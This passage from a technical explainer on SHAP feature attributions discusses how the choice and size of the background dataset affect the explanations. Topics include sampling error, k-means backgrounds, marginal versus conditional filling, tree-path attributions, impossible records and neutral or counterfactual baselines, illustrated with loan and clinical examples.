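The attributions of 0.14 and −0.14 against survivors alone also fit, since 28 adult women among 100 survivors would produce them.

The limit was still in place in 2026. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0, released that May, added a log message for when the library subsamples the background. The message is logged at the "INFO" level, which Python hides by default, so many users will not see it. A more reliable check is to compare the base value with the model's average output over all the records supplied.

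If the analyst supplies no background, the kernelshap package draws 200 records by default from the rows being explained, provided there are enough of them. A lender explaining a batch of refused applications would then be comparing each refused applicant with other refused applicants. The attributions would show why the model gave one applicant a higher risk than the rest of the batch, but not what separated the refused applicants from the people who got a loan.

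### What happens when researchers redraw the background

In an early experiment, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much the attributions change in practice. They used the same intensive care data as the study of balanced backgrounds and trained one neural network to predict death in the hospital. They then drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 records, and used each background to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients.

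According to the standard error formula, the variance of an attribution (its standard error squared) should be ten times lower with 1,000 records than with 100. The variance summed over all features was about 13 times lower. For individual features, the reduction ranged from fivefold for heart rate to about 23-fold for sodium.

Agreement on the order of the features improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the features by their total attribution across all patients, ignoring signs, and split each ranking into quarters. They compared matching quarters of two rankings using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both quarters divided by the number in either. The average index over the four quarters rose from 0.868 with 100 records to 0.924 with 1,000. The most and least important features were more likely to stay in their quarter than those in the middle. A stricter score,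 based on whether neighboring features stay next to each other in the same order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Ranking features across thousands of patients does not remove the error from the background, because every patient is compared with the same sample. If that sample happens to contain too many young people, it affects every patient's age attribution.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as the computing budget allows. They tested only one network on one dataset, but the formula gives a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

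#### A bedside alert system

A more recent study seems at first to show that 100 records are enough. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that estimates every five minutes whether a heart patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. When the risk is high, the system uses SHAP to explain the output of a tree model with 86 features, and a language model turns the five largest attributions into a short note for the doctor.

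Boulanger drew ten random backgrounds of each size and compared the resulting explanations:

| Background records | Jaccard index for the top five features | Rank correlation | Relative variation in the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.776 | 0.857 | 0.333 |
| 50 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.293 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.229 |
| 200 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.340 |

The rank correlation is 1 if two explanations put all the features in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The relative variation is the standard deviation of an attribution across redraws divided by its mean.

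A Jaccard index of 0.869 corresponds to about 4.65 shared features out of five, or about one changed feature for every three pairs of backgrounds. Boulanger describes it as roughly one feature changing between redraws, which overstates the change. The doctor's note names only the top two features, and Boulanger has not yet measured how stable those are.

Boulanger concludes that the measurements support using 100 records, because agreement hardly improves beyond that. But random sampling should not produce such a plateau. The relative variation should fall from 0.229 at 100 records to about 0.10 at 500, but it rises to 0.340. Boulanger notes that ten redraws are too few to interpret the pattern.

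SHAP's limit of 100 records is another possible explanation. Boulanger used the library's explainer for tree models, the same one as in the survival example. If he passed it backgrounds of 200 and 500 records without raising the limit, the library would have cut both to 100, and the last three rows of the table would all describe backgrounds of the same size. Until someone rules this out, the table is good evidence that 100 records are better than 25 but weak evidence that 500 are no better than 100.

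Another of Boulanger's results agrees well with the standard error formula. The attributions were most stable for eight features that describe the record-keeping, such as how recently a nurse updated the chart, with a relative variation of 0.049 at 100 records. He had expected them to be the least stable because these features hardly vary. But if a feature has nearly the same value in every background record, replacing one sample with another changes its attributions little.

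#### Thirty patients as the background

Very small backgrounds can change an explanation considerably. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. They explained its predictions for 3,670 patients five times, each time with a different random background of 30 patients.

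The average rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was 0.592. The Jaccard index for the top ten features was 0.433, so two explanations shared about six of their top ten.

The model has 79 inputs, many of them yes/no columns for a single category, such as one type of radiotherapy. A category that applies to 1% of patients would be absent from 74% of random backgrounds of this size. However, Umbrico and colleagues sampled only 300 of the roughly 6 × 10²³ possible coalitions for each explanation. Some of the disagreement may come from that sampling, and a larger background would not remove that part.

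### Small changes in size, large changes in rank

Hwang and colleagues trained five types of model on four datasets, ranging from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They explained each prediction with five different backgrounds of 100 records each, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare. The last column of the table shows how often two explanations of the same FT-Transformer prediction had different features in their top three.

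| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious late payment within two years | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

The attributions changed little. To decide what counts as a large change, Hwang and colleagues calculated how far apart two explanations would typically be if each divided a total of 0.4 among the features partly at random. Almost no pair of real explanations was that far apart. This standard is lenient, because two much closer explanations can still differ on which feature matters most. If two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.048, a change of 0.003 can reverse their order.

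On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature varied between runs. For each borrower, Hwang and colleagues averaged the size of each feature's attribution over the five runs and identified the feature with the largest average. That feature ranked first in only 70.2% of the individual runs, compared with about 96% to 97% on German Credit and Diabetes. For about two-thirds of the 9,000 borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. If the lender gave each of these borrowers one main reason for the decision, that reason would depend partly on which 100 records the software had drawn.

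On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset in which only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, explanations of confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) were sometimes less consistent than those of predictions near 50%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for confident predictions may be so small and close together that minor changes reorder them.

The top three features for the same prediction can differ completely between runs. The model gave one applicant in German Credit a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three features were the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration, while in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Across the five runs, the attribution of the loan amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case. For the median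 applicant in the dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

#### Separating the background from the coalitions

Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of this disagreement to the background, because they could not fully control the random sampling of coalitions.

The problem mainly affects German Credit. Its 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. The ten features of Give Me Some Credit form 1,024 coalitions, so the same limit covers them all. The leading feature on that dataset is therefore probably unstable because of the background.

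Results with the whole training set as the background support this reading. On Diabetes, where the software also evaluated every coalition, the disagreement between runs fell to practically zero with all 313 training records. On German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two types of neural network with all 790 training records. Using every record removes the error from sampling the background, so the remaining disagreement must come from sampling the coalitions.

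Larger samples also helped on the bigger dataset, Give Me Some Credit. For FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600, though agreement did not improve with every increase in sample size. The standard error should be a quarter as large with 1,600 records as with 100, but rankings improve more slowly because some features have almost the same attribution.

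Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, but on the two large ones, redrawing the background had the larger effect. A larger background would therefore do little to stabilize an explanation if the lender often retrains its model on a small dataset.

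### Cluster centers and compressed samples

An analyst can try to summarize the dataset with a few well-chosen records instead of drawing them at random. A common method groups the records with k-means and uses the center of each group as a background record. In the version Hwang and colleagues tested, the software rounds each value in a center to the nearest value in the data. The resulting record may still not match any real person, because its values can come from different people.

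The groups are much the same on every run, so the explanations are too. But they can consistently differ from those the full dataset would give, because each center has the same drawback as any other mean record.

The loan example shows the effect. Suppose the lender reduces its archive to two centers. Debt ranges from 20% to 50% and missed payments only from 0 to 1, so k-means on the raw numbers groups the records by debt. The centers are (20%, 0.5) and (50%, 0.5), and the refusal rule outputs 0 for both. Here is what the applicant's attributions become:

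| Background | Base value | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Center (20%, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Center (50%, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both centers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two centers make missed payments seem three times as important as debt on every run. Rounding half a missed payment down to zero gives the same result. A random sample would give slightly different results each time, but they would average 0.375 for both features.

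Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem in real data when they explained a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. With a background of 100 k-means centers, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of cases. With 100 random records, they differed in only 6%. Decision trees may be especially vulnerable because moving a value slightly across a threshold can send a record down a different branch.

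Across all model types, the k-means attributions were about three to eight times further from the full-data results than the attributions from random records. These figures are less certain for the neural networks, because the model's outputs differed slightly between some of the runs being compared. This does not affect the decision tree results.

The k-means attributions are correct for a comparison with the cluster centers, but few analysts would deliberately compare an applicant with 100 artificial records.

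The centers also need weights, since one group may contain five unusual borrowers and another 5,000 typical ones. According to Hwang and colleagues, the library's Kernel SHAP method weights each center by the size of its group, while its Permutation SHAP method gives all centers equal weight. The same centers can therefore represent different populations, depending on the method.

#### Choosing real records more carefully

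A third approach uses kernel thinning to select real records that, together, resemble the full dataset more closely than a random sample would. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "compress then explain". Because the records are real, the background avoids the artificial averages that k-means produces.

Hwang and colleagues found that compressing the background data helped in some cases but not in others. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature kept its place in 80.3% of runs with compressed samples, compared with 70.2% with random ones. The leading feature differed between 32.0% of pairs of runs with compressed samples, compared with 42.9% with random ones. On Diabetes and German Credit, however, compressed samples were slightly less consistent than random ones. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, compressed samples gave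 a different top three from the full training set in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for random samples.

The method selects a sample to match the distribution of the features, but the error in an attribution depends on how the model's output changes with those features. A sample can closely match the ages and incomes in the archive and still contain too many people on one side of a threshold that affects the model's output.

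Hwang and colleagues also tried stratifying by the model's output, sorting the training records into fifths by predicted probability and drawing 20 from each. This makes the base value more accurate, but the attributions can still vary because two people with the same predicted risk can have it for different reasons. The top three features still changed between runs.

Random sampling is a sensible default when the analyst has the compute to use enough records, because its errors show up when another sample is drawn and shrink as the sample grows. K-means produces an error that repeated runs do not reveal, so anyone who uses it should compare at least a few explanations with those from a large random background.

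### Choosing a size that the budget allows

For methods that work with any model, running time can soon limit the size of the background. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S data-center GPU to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 background records and 1,024 coalitions. This required about 920 million model runs and took just under ten seconds per prediction. If running time grew in proportion to the number of background records, 1,600 records would take 16 days.

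Explanations of tree models are much faster to compute because the software can use the structure of the trees. Boulanger's system calculates an explanation with 100 background records in a median of 2.55 milliseconds. With 1,000 records, it would take about 26 milliseconds if the time grew in proportion. That would hardly matter for a system that updates every five minutes, so there is little reason to settle for 100 records with a model like this.

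For slower models, Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a trial run with 100 records and multiplying. The same trial can show how many records the analyst needs. To reach a standard error of e, the background must have

K = (s / e)²

records. For the applicant's debt, s is 0.41, so a standard error of 0.02 takes about 430 records and 0.01 takes about 1,720.

If the order of two features matters more than their exact attributions, the analyst can apply the formula to the difference between their attributions. In the archive with slightly more records like B than like C, this difference averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.705. With about 800 records, the average difference would be twice its standard error, and the features would be in the right order about 98% of the time. Features with closer attributions would need many more records, and it may be more sensible to report them as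 tied.

An analyst who has enough compute for 500 background records can split them into five separate backgrounds of 100, which takes the same number of model runs as using them all at once. If the software evaluates every coalition, the average of the five explanations equals the explanation from a single background of all 500, because the attributions are averages over records. The five explanations also show how much each attribution varies between backgrounds. Dividing the standard deviation of the five results by √5 estimates the standard error of their average.

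Fixing the random seed, as Boulanger does, makes an explanation reproducible but not more accurate. The software draws the same 100 records every time, so the explanation repeats whatever error that sample contains. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the median and range of each attribution over several runs, along with how often each feature reached the top three. For the German Credit applicant with a 94% predicted risk, a loan officer would see from such a report that savings, the checking account and the loan amount each reached the top three in three of the five runs, and that none of them was a reliable main reason.

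## Should substitute values fit the rest of the record?

Suppose a model predicts a person's medical costs from features including age and years of employment. To explain its prediction for a 10-year-old, SHAP has to evaluate the coalition in which age is present and years of employment is absent. If it takes years of employment from a background record, the resulting composite record might describe a 10-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

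The model still returns a prediction for this impossible child, and SHAP counts it toward the attributions like any other. But no training record looked like this, so the prediction may mean little.

A better sample of rows does not solve the problem. If 60% of the people in the background have worked for at least 20 years, about 60% of the composite records for this coalition will be impossible, whether the analyst uses 100 records or 100,000. Each background record describes a real person, and becomes impossible only when the software combines that person's employment with the child's age. Restricting the background to children would help, but the child would then be compared only with other children.

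### Marginal and conditional filling

The alternative is to choose substitute values that fit the features already present. In the formulas below, x is the record being explained, X is a record drawn at random from the background population, and E is the average over such draws.

- Marginal filling: v(S) = E[ f(x on the features in S, X on all other features) ]
- Conditional filling: v(S) = E[ f(X) given that X equals x on the features in S ]

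When only the child's age of 10 is present, marginal filling averages the model's output over records that combine that age with the employment histories of everyone in the background dataset, while conditional filling averages it over actual 10-year-olds. The two averages are equal if the features are independent.

A duplicated feature shows how they differ. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. Both features average 0, and the record to explain is (1, 1).

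| Present features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Marginal filling ignores x₂ when it fills in x₁, so the output averages 0. Conditional filling uses the fact that x₁ must be 1 whenever x₂ is 1. The attributions are:

- Marginal filling: 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂
- Conditional filling: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5 for each feature

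Conditional filling therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

### The causal argument for marginal filling

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example to argue that conditional filling is a mistake. Lundberg and Lee used marginal filling only as an approximation to conditional filling. Janzing and colleagues think marginal filling was the right definition, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately was misguided.

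Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that someone is 10 years old, we also learn that they have probably never had a job. If we type 10 into the model's age field, the other fields stay as they were. An explanation of a model should describe how its inputs affect its output, so we should set the value. The absent features should then keep their usual distribution, including any links among themselves, but lose their link to the features we set. Marginal filling with whole background records does this.

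The model's inputs are the only causes of its output, whether age affects employment or a third factor affects both. The argument therefore doesn't require knowing what causes what in the real world. For this reason, researchers often call marginal filling "interventional" and conditional filling "observational".

Sundararajan and Najmi found that unused features also received credit in real data. Their linear model, trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features. Conditional filling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that this could mislead a fairness review. A developer might deliberately leave a sensitive feature out of a model, but the attributions could still make the model appear to depend on it.

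Janzing and colleagues also tested both approaches on linear models and found larger errors with conditional filling. However, they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal filling gives this same answer, so the test could not have favored conditional filling.

### The case for conditional filling

The main objection to marginal filling is that it makes the explanation depend on outputs that no real record would ever produce. In the duplicate-feature example, the models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give identical predictions for every real record, because the two features are always equal. For the record (1, 1), marginal filling gives these attributions:

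| Model | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 11 | −10 |

Conditional filling gives 0.5 and 0.5 for all three models. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument that conditional filling always gives the same explanation for two models that agree on all realistic data, while marginal filling may not. Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose. The three models would behave very differently if a data-entry error made x₁ and x₂ unequal, and only marginal filling reveals this.

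Frye and colleagues showed that marginal filling can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty whenever changing the recorded sex changed the output. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. With marginal filling, the average attribution of sex fell to zero after retraining, but with conditional filling it was similar for both networks.

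Sundararajan and Najmi worry about this same property. A nonzero conditional attribution for sex means that knowing a person's sex helps to predict the model's output. The model may be using other features as a stand-in for sex, or it may use working hours for an ordinary reason while men and women happen to work different hours. An auditor cannot tell which from the attribution alone.

Frye and colleagues also designed a test in which the right explanation was known. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were close to 0 and the other 15 were close to 1, or the reverse. They trained a model that identified these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features.

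With marginal filling, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with conditional filling. Marginal filling did worse because it kept joining part of a record of zeros to part of a record of ones, which created new outliers, and the model was trained to detect outliers. This makes outlier detection an especially hard case for marginal filling, and the error rates may not carry over to a model that predicts loan defaults.

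### Choosing according to the purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither approach is better in general. Marginal filling suits someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional filling suits someone who wants to use the model to learn about the process that produced the data.

For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen because the model's score (the log odds of default) is linear in the features, so replacing a feature with its average changes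 the score by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The result illustrates what marginal attributions measure, but it is not independent evidence for them.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. A biologist looking for genes to test would want to know about a gene that the model dropped only because a similar one was available.

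Using an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over similar features, also helped marginal filling find more of the true genes. Tuning and training it took seconds, while the calculations for conditional filling took six hours on a laptop.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit even though the model did not use it, and the other features received less. Under marginal filling, an unused feature receives no credit, and adding it does not change the other features' attributions.

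*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which sets the present features and lets the absent ones respond as they would in the world. Setting a person's age would then change their likely years of employment, but not the reverse. In the duplicate-feature example, x₂ gets 0.5 if it causes x₁, and 0 if x₁ causes x₂ or if a third factor causes both. Unlike marginal filling, this method requires the analyst to know the causal links among the features.

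### Why conditional filling is hard to calculate

The simplest way to estimate a conditional average is to use only the background records that match the explained record on the present features. This soon fails when features take many different values. If each of a person's values is unique in the data, the only match for any coalition is that person. The first feature switched on accounts for the entire difference from the average output, and the others add nothing. Since each feature comes first equally often, all of them get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result.

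Allowing approximate matches helps, but someone has to choose how close a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried margins of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different attributions.

The number of matches also shrinks quickly as more features are present. Suppose an archive has a million records, and the analyst counts two values as a match if they fall in the same tenth of the data. If the features were independent, about 100,000 records would match on one feature, 1,000 on three, and one on six. Links between the features change these numbers, but matches still become scarce.

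Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose several ways around this:

- Assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which has a formula for the absent values given the present ones.
- Convert each column to a bell-shaped scale first, apply the same formula, and convert the results back.
- Use real training records, giving more weight to those that resemble the explained record on the present features.
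- Use weighted records when up to three features are present and one of the formulas when there are more.

The third method needs a setting for how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls quickly, the estimate relies on a few records and becomes unstable. If it hardly falls, the method is almost the same as marginal filling.

Aas and colleagues simulated ten features from a skewed distribution and measured each method's average error against the true conditional attributions. The error was 1.18 with marginal filling, 0.38 with the normal distribution, 0.31 with weighted records and 0.20 with the best combination of methods. Marginal filling was bound to do badly on this measure, so the figures help compare ways to estimate conditional filling but do not show that conditional filling is the right goal.

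They also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, conditional filling showed a group of related features raising the predicted risk more than any other group, while marginal filling showed the same group lowering it the most. The choice of method can therefore reverse an explanation.

These methods work with numbers, so they are awkward for tables with many categories. Lingjærde, Jullum and Sellereite's *shapr*, the guide to an R package for conditional filling, describes an alternative that handles both numbers and categories. For each coalition, the software fits a decision tree that sorts the training records by the features in that coalition. It then finds the leaf where the explained record falls and draws substitute values from the training records in that leaf.

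Another approach skips the substitute values and predicts the model's output directly. Frye and colleagues trained a second neural network to do this from records with some features hidden, so one network covers every coalition. On survey data about drug use, the network's mean squared error was 0.0441, compared with a calculated minimum of 0.0436. Marginal filling had an error of 0.0634.

Computing time remains a problem as the number of features grows. Olsen and Christensen explained 162 predictions from a census model with 14 features, which form 16,384 coalitions. Fitting a separate estimate for each coalition took about three days with TabPFN on a GPU. A slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35 days of CPU time.

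### The tree-path option

For models made of decision trees, the SHAP library has an option, `tree_path_dependent`, that needs no background dataset. According to SHAP's documentation, it uses the number of training records that went down each path of the tree, which the model already stores. If a tree splits on a present feature, the calculation follows the explained record's branch. If it splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by how many training records took each.

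This looks like conditional filling, because the counts further down a tree reflect the splits above them. However, the result depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the lender trained its refusal rule on 100 people: 40 like A (20% debt, no missed payments), 10 like B (20%, 1), 10 like C (50%, 0) and 40 like D (50%, 1). The tree first checks whether debt exceeds 40% of income and then, if it does, whether the applicant has missed a payment. For the refused applicant (50%, 1), the three methods give:

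| | Marginal filling | Conditional filling | Tree-path option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no features present | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output with only debt present | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output with only missed payments present | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Output with both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of debt** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| **Attribution of missed payments** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

With only debt present, the tree-path calculation reaches the second split, where 40 of the 50 training records had a missed payment, so the output is 0.8. With only missed payments present, it follows both branches of the first split. Half the training records had low debt, so the output is 0.5, even though 80% of the people with a missed payment had high debt.

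If the tree checked missed payments first, it would make the same decisions, but the attributions would be 0.15 for debt and 0.45 for missed payments. Frye and colleagues saw a similar effect in the drug-use data, where the tree-path attributions roughly followed the marginal ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, the tree-path and marginal attributions were equally far from the conditional ones, with an error of 1.18 for both.

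An analyst can end up using the tree-path option by accident, because since version 0.47 the library's explainer for tree models has used it whenever the analyst doesn't supply a background dataset. If the analyst supplies one, the explainer uses marginal filling. The tree-path option always compares the applicant with the model's training population, so it can't be used for comparisons with a narrower group, such as people who got a loan.

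### Ruling out impossible records

*RelShap*, published in August 2026, excludes combinations that break known rules but does not estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Where no rule applies, it uses marginal filling.

Many of the rules come from the database behind the table. One type is a functional dependency, in which one feature fully determines another. For example, a lender's table might contain both an applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) derived from it. Other rules restrict values, such as which currencies can appear with a region, or prevent two categories from applying at once. The software collects these rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table and patterns in the data, and the analyst can review them.

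In *RelShap*'s main example, a lender has refused a 35-year-old applicant. Marginal filling combines the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old's record. *RelShap* sets the life stage to "middle", because age determines it, and copies the other values from the 63-year-old. Under marginal filling, life stage had the largest attribution, at 0.23. When life stage was set from age instead, its attribution was zero and age ranked first. Both calculations used every coalition and every background record, so sampling error did not cause the change.

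A second experiment used an artificial model that added a penalty for any impossible combination of age and life stage. Real records never triggered the penalty, so their outputs depended only on whether the person was over 50. Marginal filling produced impossible combinations in 31.8% of coalitions, estimated conditional filling in 4.8%, and *RelShap* in none. Only *RelShap* gave age a larger attribution than life stage every time, however large the penalty was.

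The experiment shows that estimated conditional filling can still produce some impossible records. But the model was built to apply a penalty only to such records, which guaranteed an advantage for a method that avoids them. Without the penalty, marginal filling would have given life stage an attribution of exactly zero, because the model would not have used it.

Tests on nine datasets with four types of model suggest that impossible records are common. An average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one of the basic rules, depending on the sampling method. Applying these rules changed roughly one of the top three features in a typical explanation. Nobody knows the correct attributions for the real datasets, and *RelShap* has not yet been tested with users.

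The method also depends on the rules being true. In a small table, every applicant might have a different income, so income would appear to determine all the other features. *RelShap* acknowledges that such false rules would distort the explanations. An optional setting that traces values back to the original database carries a similar risk. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so once the age is present, this setting also fixes the employment status and total transactions at that applicant's values, even though another 35-year-old could have different ones.

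## Can a background be neutral in the model's output?

An age or an income has no neutral value, but a model's output sometimes does. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, then 20% is a natural point of comparison. A hospital might instead compare a patient's predicted risk with the average. Some researchers therefore choose a neutral output first and then look for inputs that produce it.

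Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that when a model predicts a quantity, the user should name the reference output as part of the question. In their example, an auctioned item sells for the highest bid, and one person bids 1,100 while another bids 900. If the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the useful question is why the price was 1,100 rather than 1,000, and only the first bidder accounts for that difference.

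However, many pairs of bids would lead to a price of 1,000, and the Shapley formula gives different results for them:

| Reference bids | Price at the reference | First bidder's attribution | Second bidder's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 650 | 450 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | −50 |

The reference output determines what the attributions add up to, but not how SHAP divides the total. Letzgus and colleagues warn that using a single reference input can bias an explanation, and that averaging over several reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

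### A point on the decision threshold

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call an output neutral if the decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below it. They construct a single baseline for which the model produces that output.

Their method is simplest for a network with one layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a function that never decreases. The search works as follows:

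1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1, starting at 0.
2. For each feature with a positive weight, take the value that a share p of the records fall below.
3. For every other feature, take the value that a share 1 − p of the records fall below.
4. Run the model on the resulting row.
5. Increase p in small steps until the output is close enough to the threshold.

At p = 0, every feature has the value that lowers the output most, and at p = 1, every feature has the value that raises it most. The output must equal the threshold somewhere in between if the model can produce that output and neither the model nor the features' distributions have jumps.

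For example, suppose a lender's risk score is 0.02 times the debt percentage minus 0.01 times income in thousands of dollars, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. Debt is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and income from $20,000 to $120,000. The search stops at p = 0.6, which gives a debt of 60% and an income of $60,000. An applicant with a debt of 80% and an income of $40,000 scores 1.2, so the attributions add up to 0.6. Other baselines on the threshold divide this total differently:

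| Baseline | Score | Attribution of debt | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% debt, $60,000 income | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% debt, $40,000 income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80% debt, $100,000 income | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Izzo and colleagues justify the first row on grounds of fairness, since it puts both features equally far along the path from lowest to highest risk. That is a reasonable way to break the tie, but it is a rule about feature values that does not follow from the neutral output alone.

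The method also depends on monotonicity: raising a feature must always move the output in the same direction or leave it unchanged. In a network with several layers, a higher income might lower the predicted risk for some people and raise it for others. Izzo and colleagues deal with this by splitting such a network into many one-layer networks and working backward from the output. This produces several baselines, each for a different part of the network, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

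One study tested a neutral baseline on 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and on records of credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. The researchers compared it with baselines of zeros and averages, the most distant record, and a sample of the data. In one test, they removed features and used the absolute log odds to measure how far the predicted probability was from 50%. Only the neutral baseline brought this measure steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. However, it reaches zero by design, because replacing every feature with its neutral value gives an output of exactly 50%.

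In the other, more independent test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. The data sample ranked the features best on the artificial datasets, and the neutral baseline did so on the credit card data. They conclude that the two do equally well. The reason to prefer the neutral baseline is therefore its interpretation, since its attributions add up to the distance from the decision threshold.

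### Similar people who got the other decision

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of counterfactuals as the background. A counterfactual is a plausible input that is close to the explained one but leads to a different decision. A refused loan applicant, for example, may be more interested in real people who were only slightly different and got a loan.

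One method converts each feature to percentiles, so that differences in age and income are on the same scale. It then selects the 100 training records that are nearest to the applicant, by the sum of the percentile differences, from those with the opposite decision to the applicant's. SHAP uses these records as it would any other background, but each applicant gets a different one.

The outputs of these records are not exactly neutral, because they all lie on the other side of the threshold from the applicant's. The closer they are to the threshold, the closer the sum of the attributions is to the applicant's distance from it.

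Albini and colleagues add a direction to each attribution, because the applicant cannot tell from the attribution alone which way to change a feature. For example, if the applicant's income is below the average of the selected records, the recommended change is a higher income.

They tested the explanations on home-equity loans, LendingClub loans and wine quality, using up to 4,000 adverse predictions from each dataset. They assumed that a person would change only the few features with the largest positive attributions, in the recommended direction, and measured how much those features had to change before the decision changed. On all three datasets, the counterfactual background more often led to a smaller required change than backgrounds drawn from the whole training set or from everyone with the opposite outcome.

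The comparison does not isolate the effect of the background, because the counterfactual explanations also came with directions tailored to each person. The others used one direction per feature for the whole dataset, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better directions. The test also used simulated people, so it did not measure how real applicants would respond.

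If the model's output is only yes or no, the attributions always add up to 1. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* with a rule that outputs 1 if condition 1 holds and either condition 2 or both conditions 3 and 4 hold. The counterfactual changes all four conditions and a fifth feature that the rule ignores. The Shapley formula gives 7/12 to condition 1, 3/12 to condition 2, 1/12 each to conditions 3 and 4, and nothing to the fifth feature. A simpler method that divides the credit equally among the changed features would give each 1/5.

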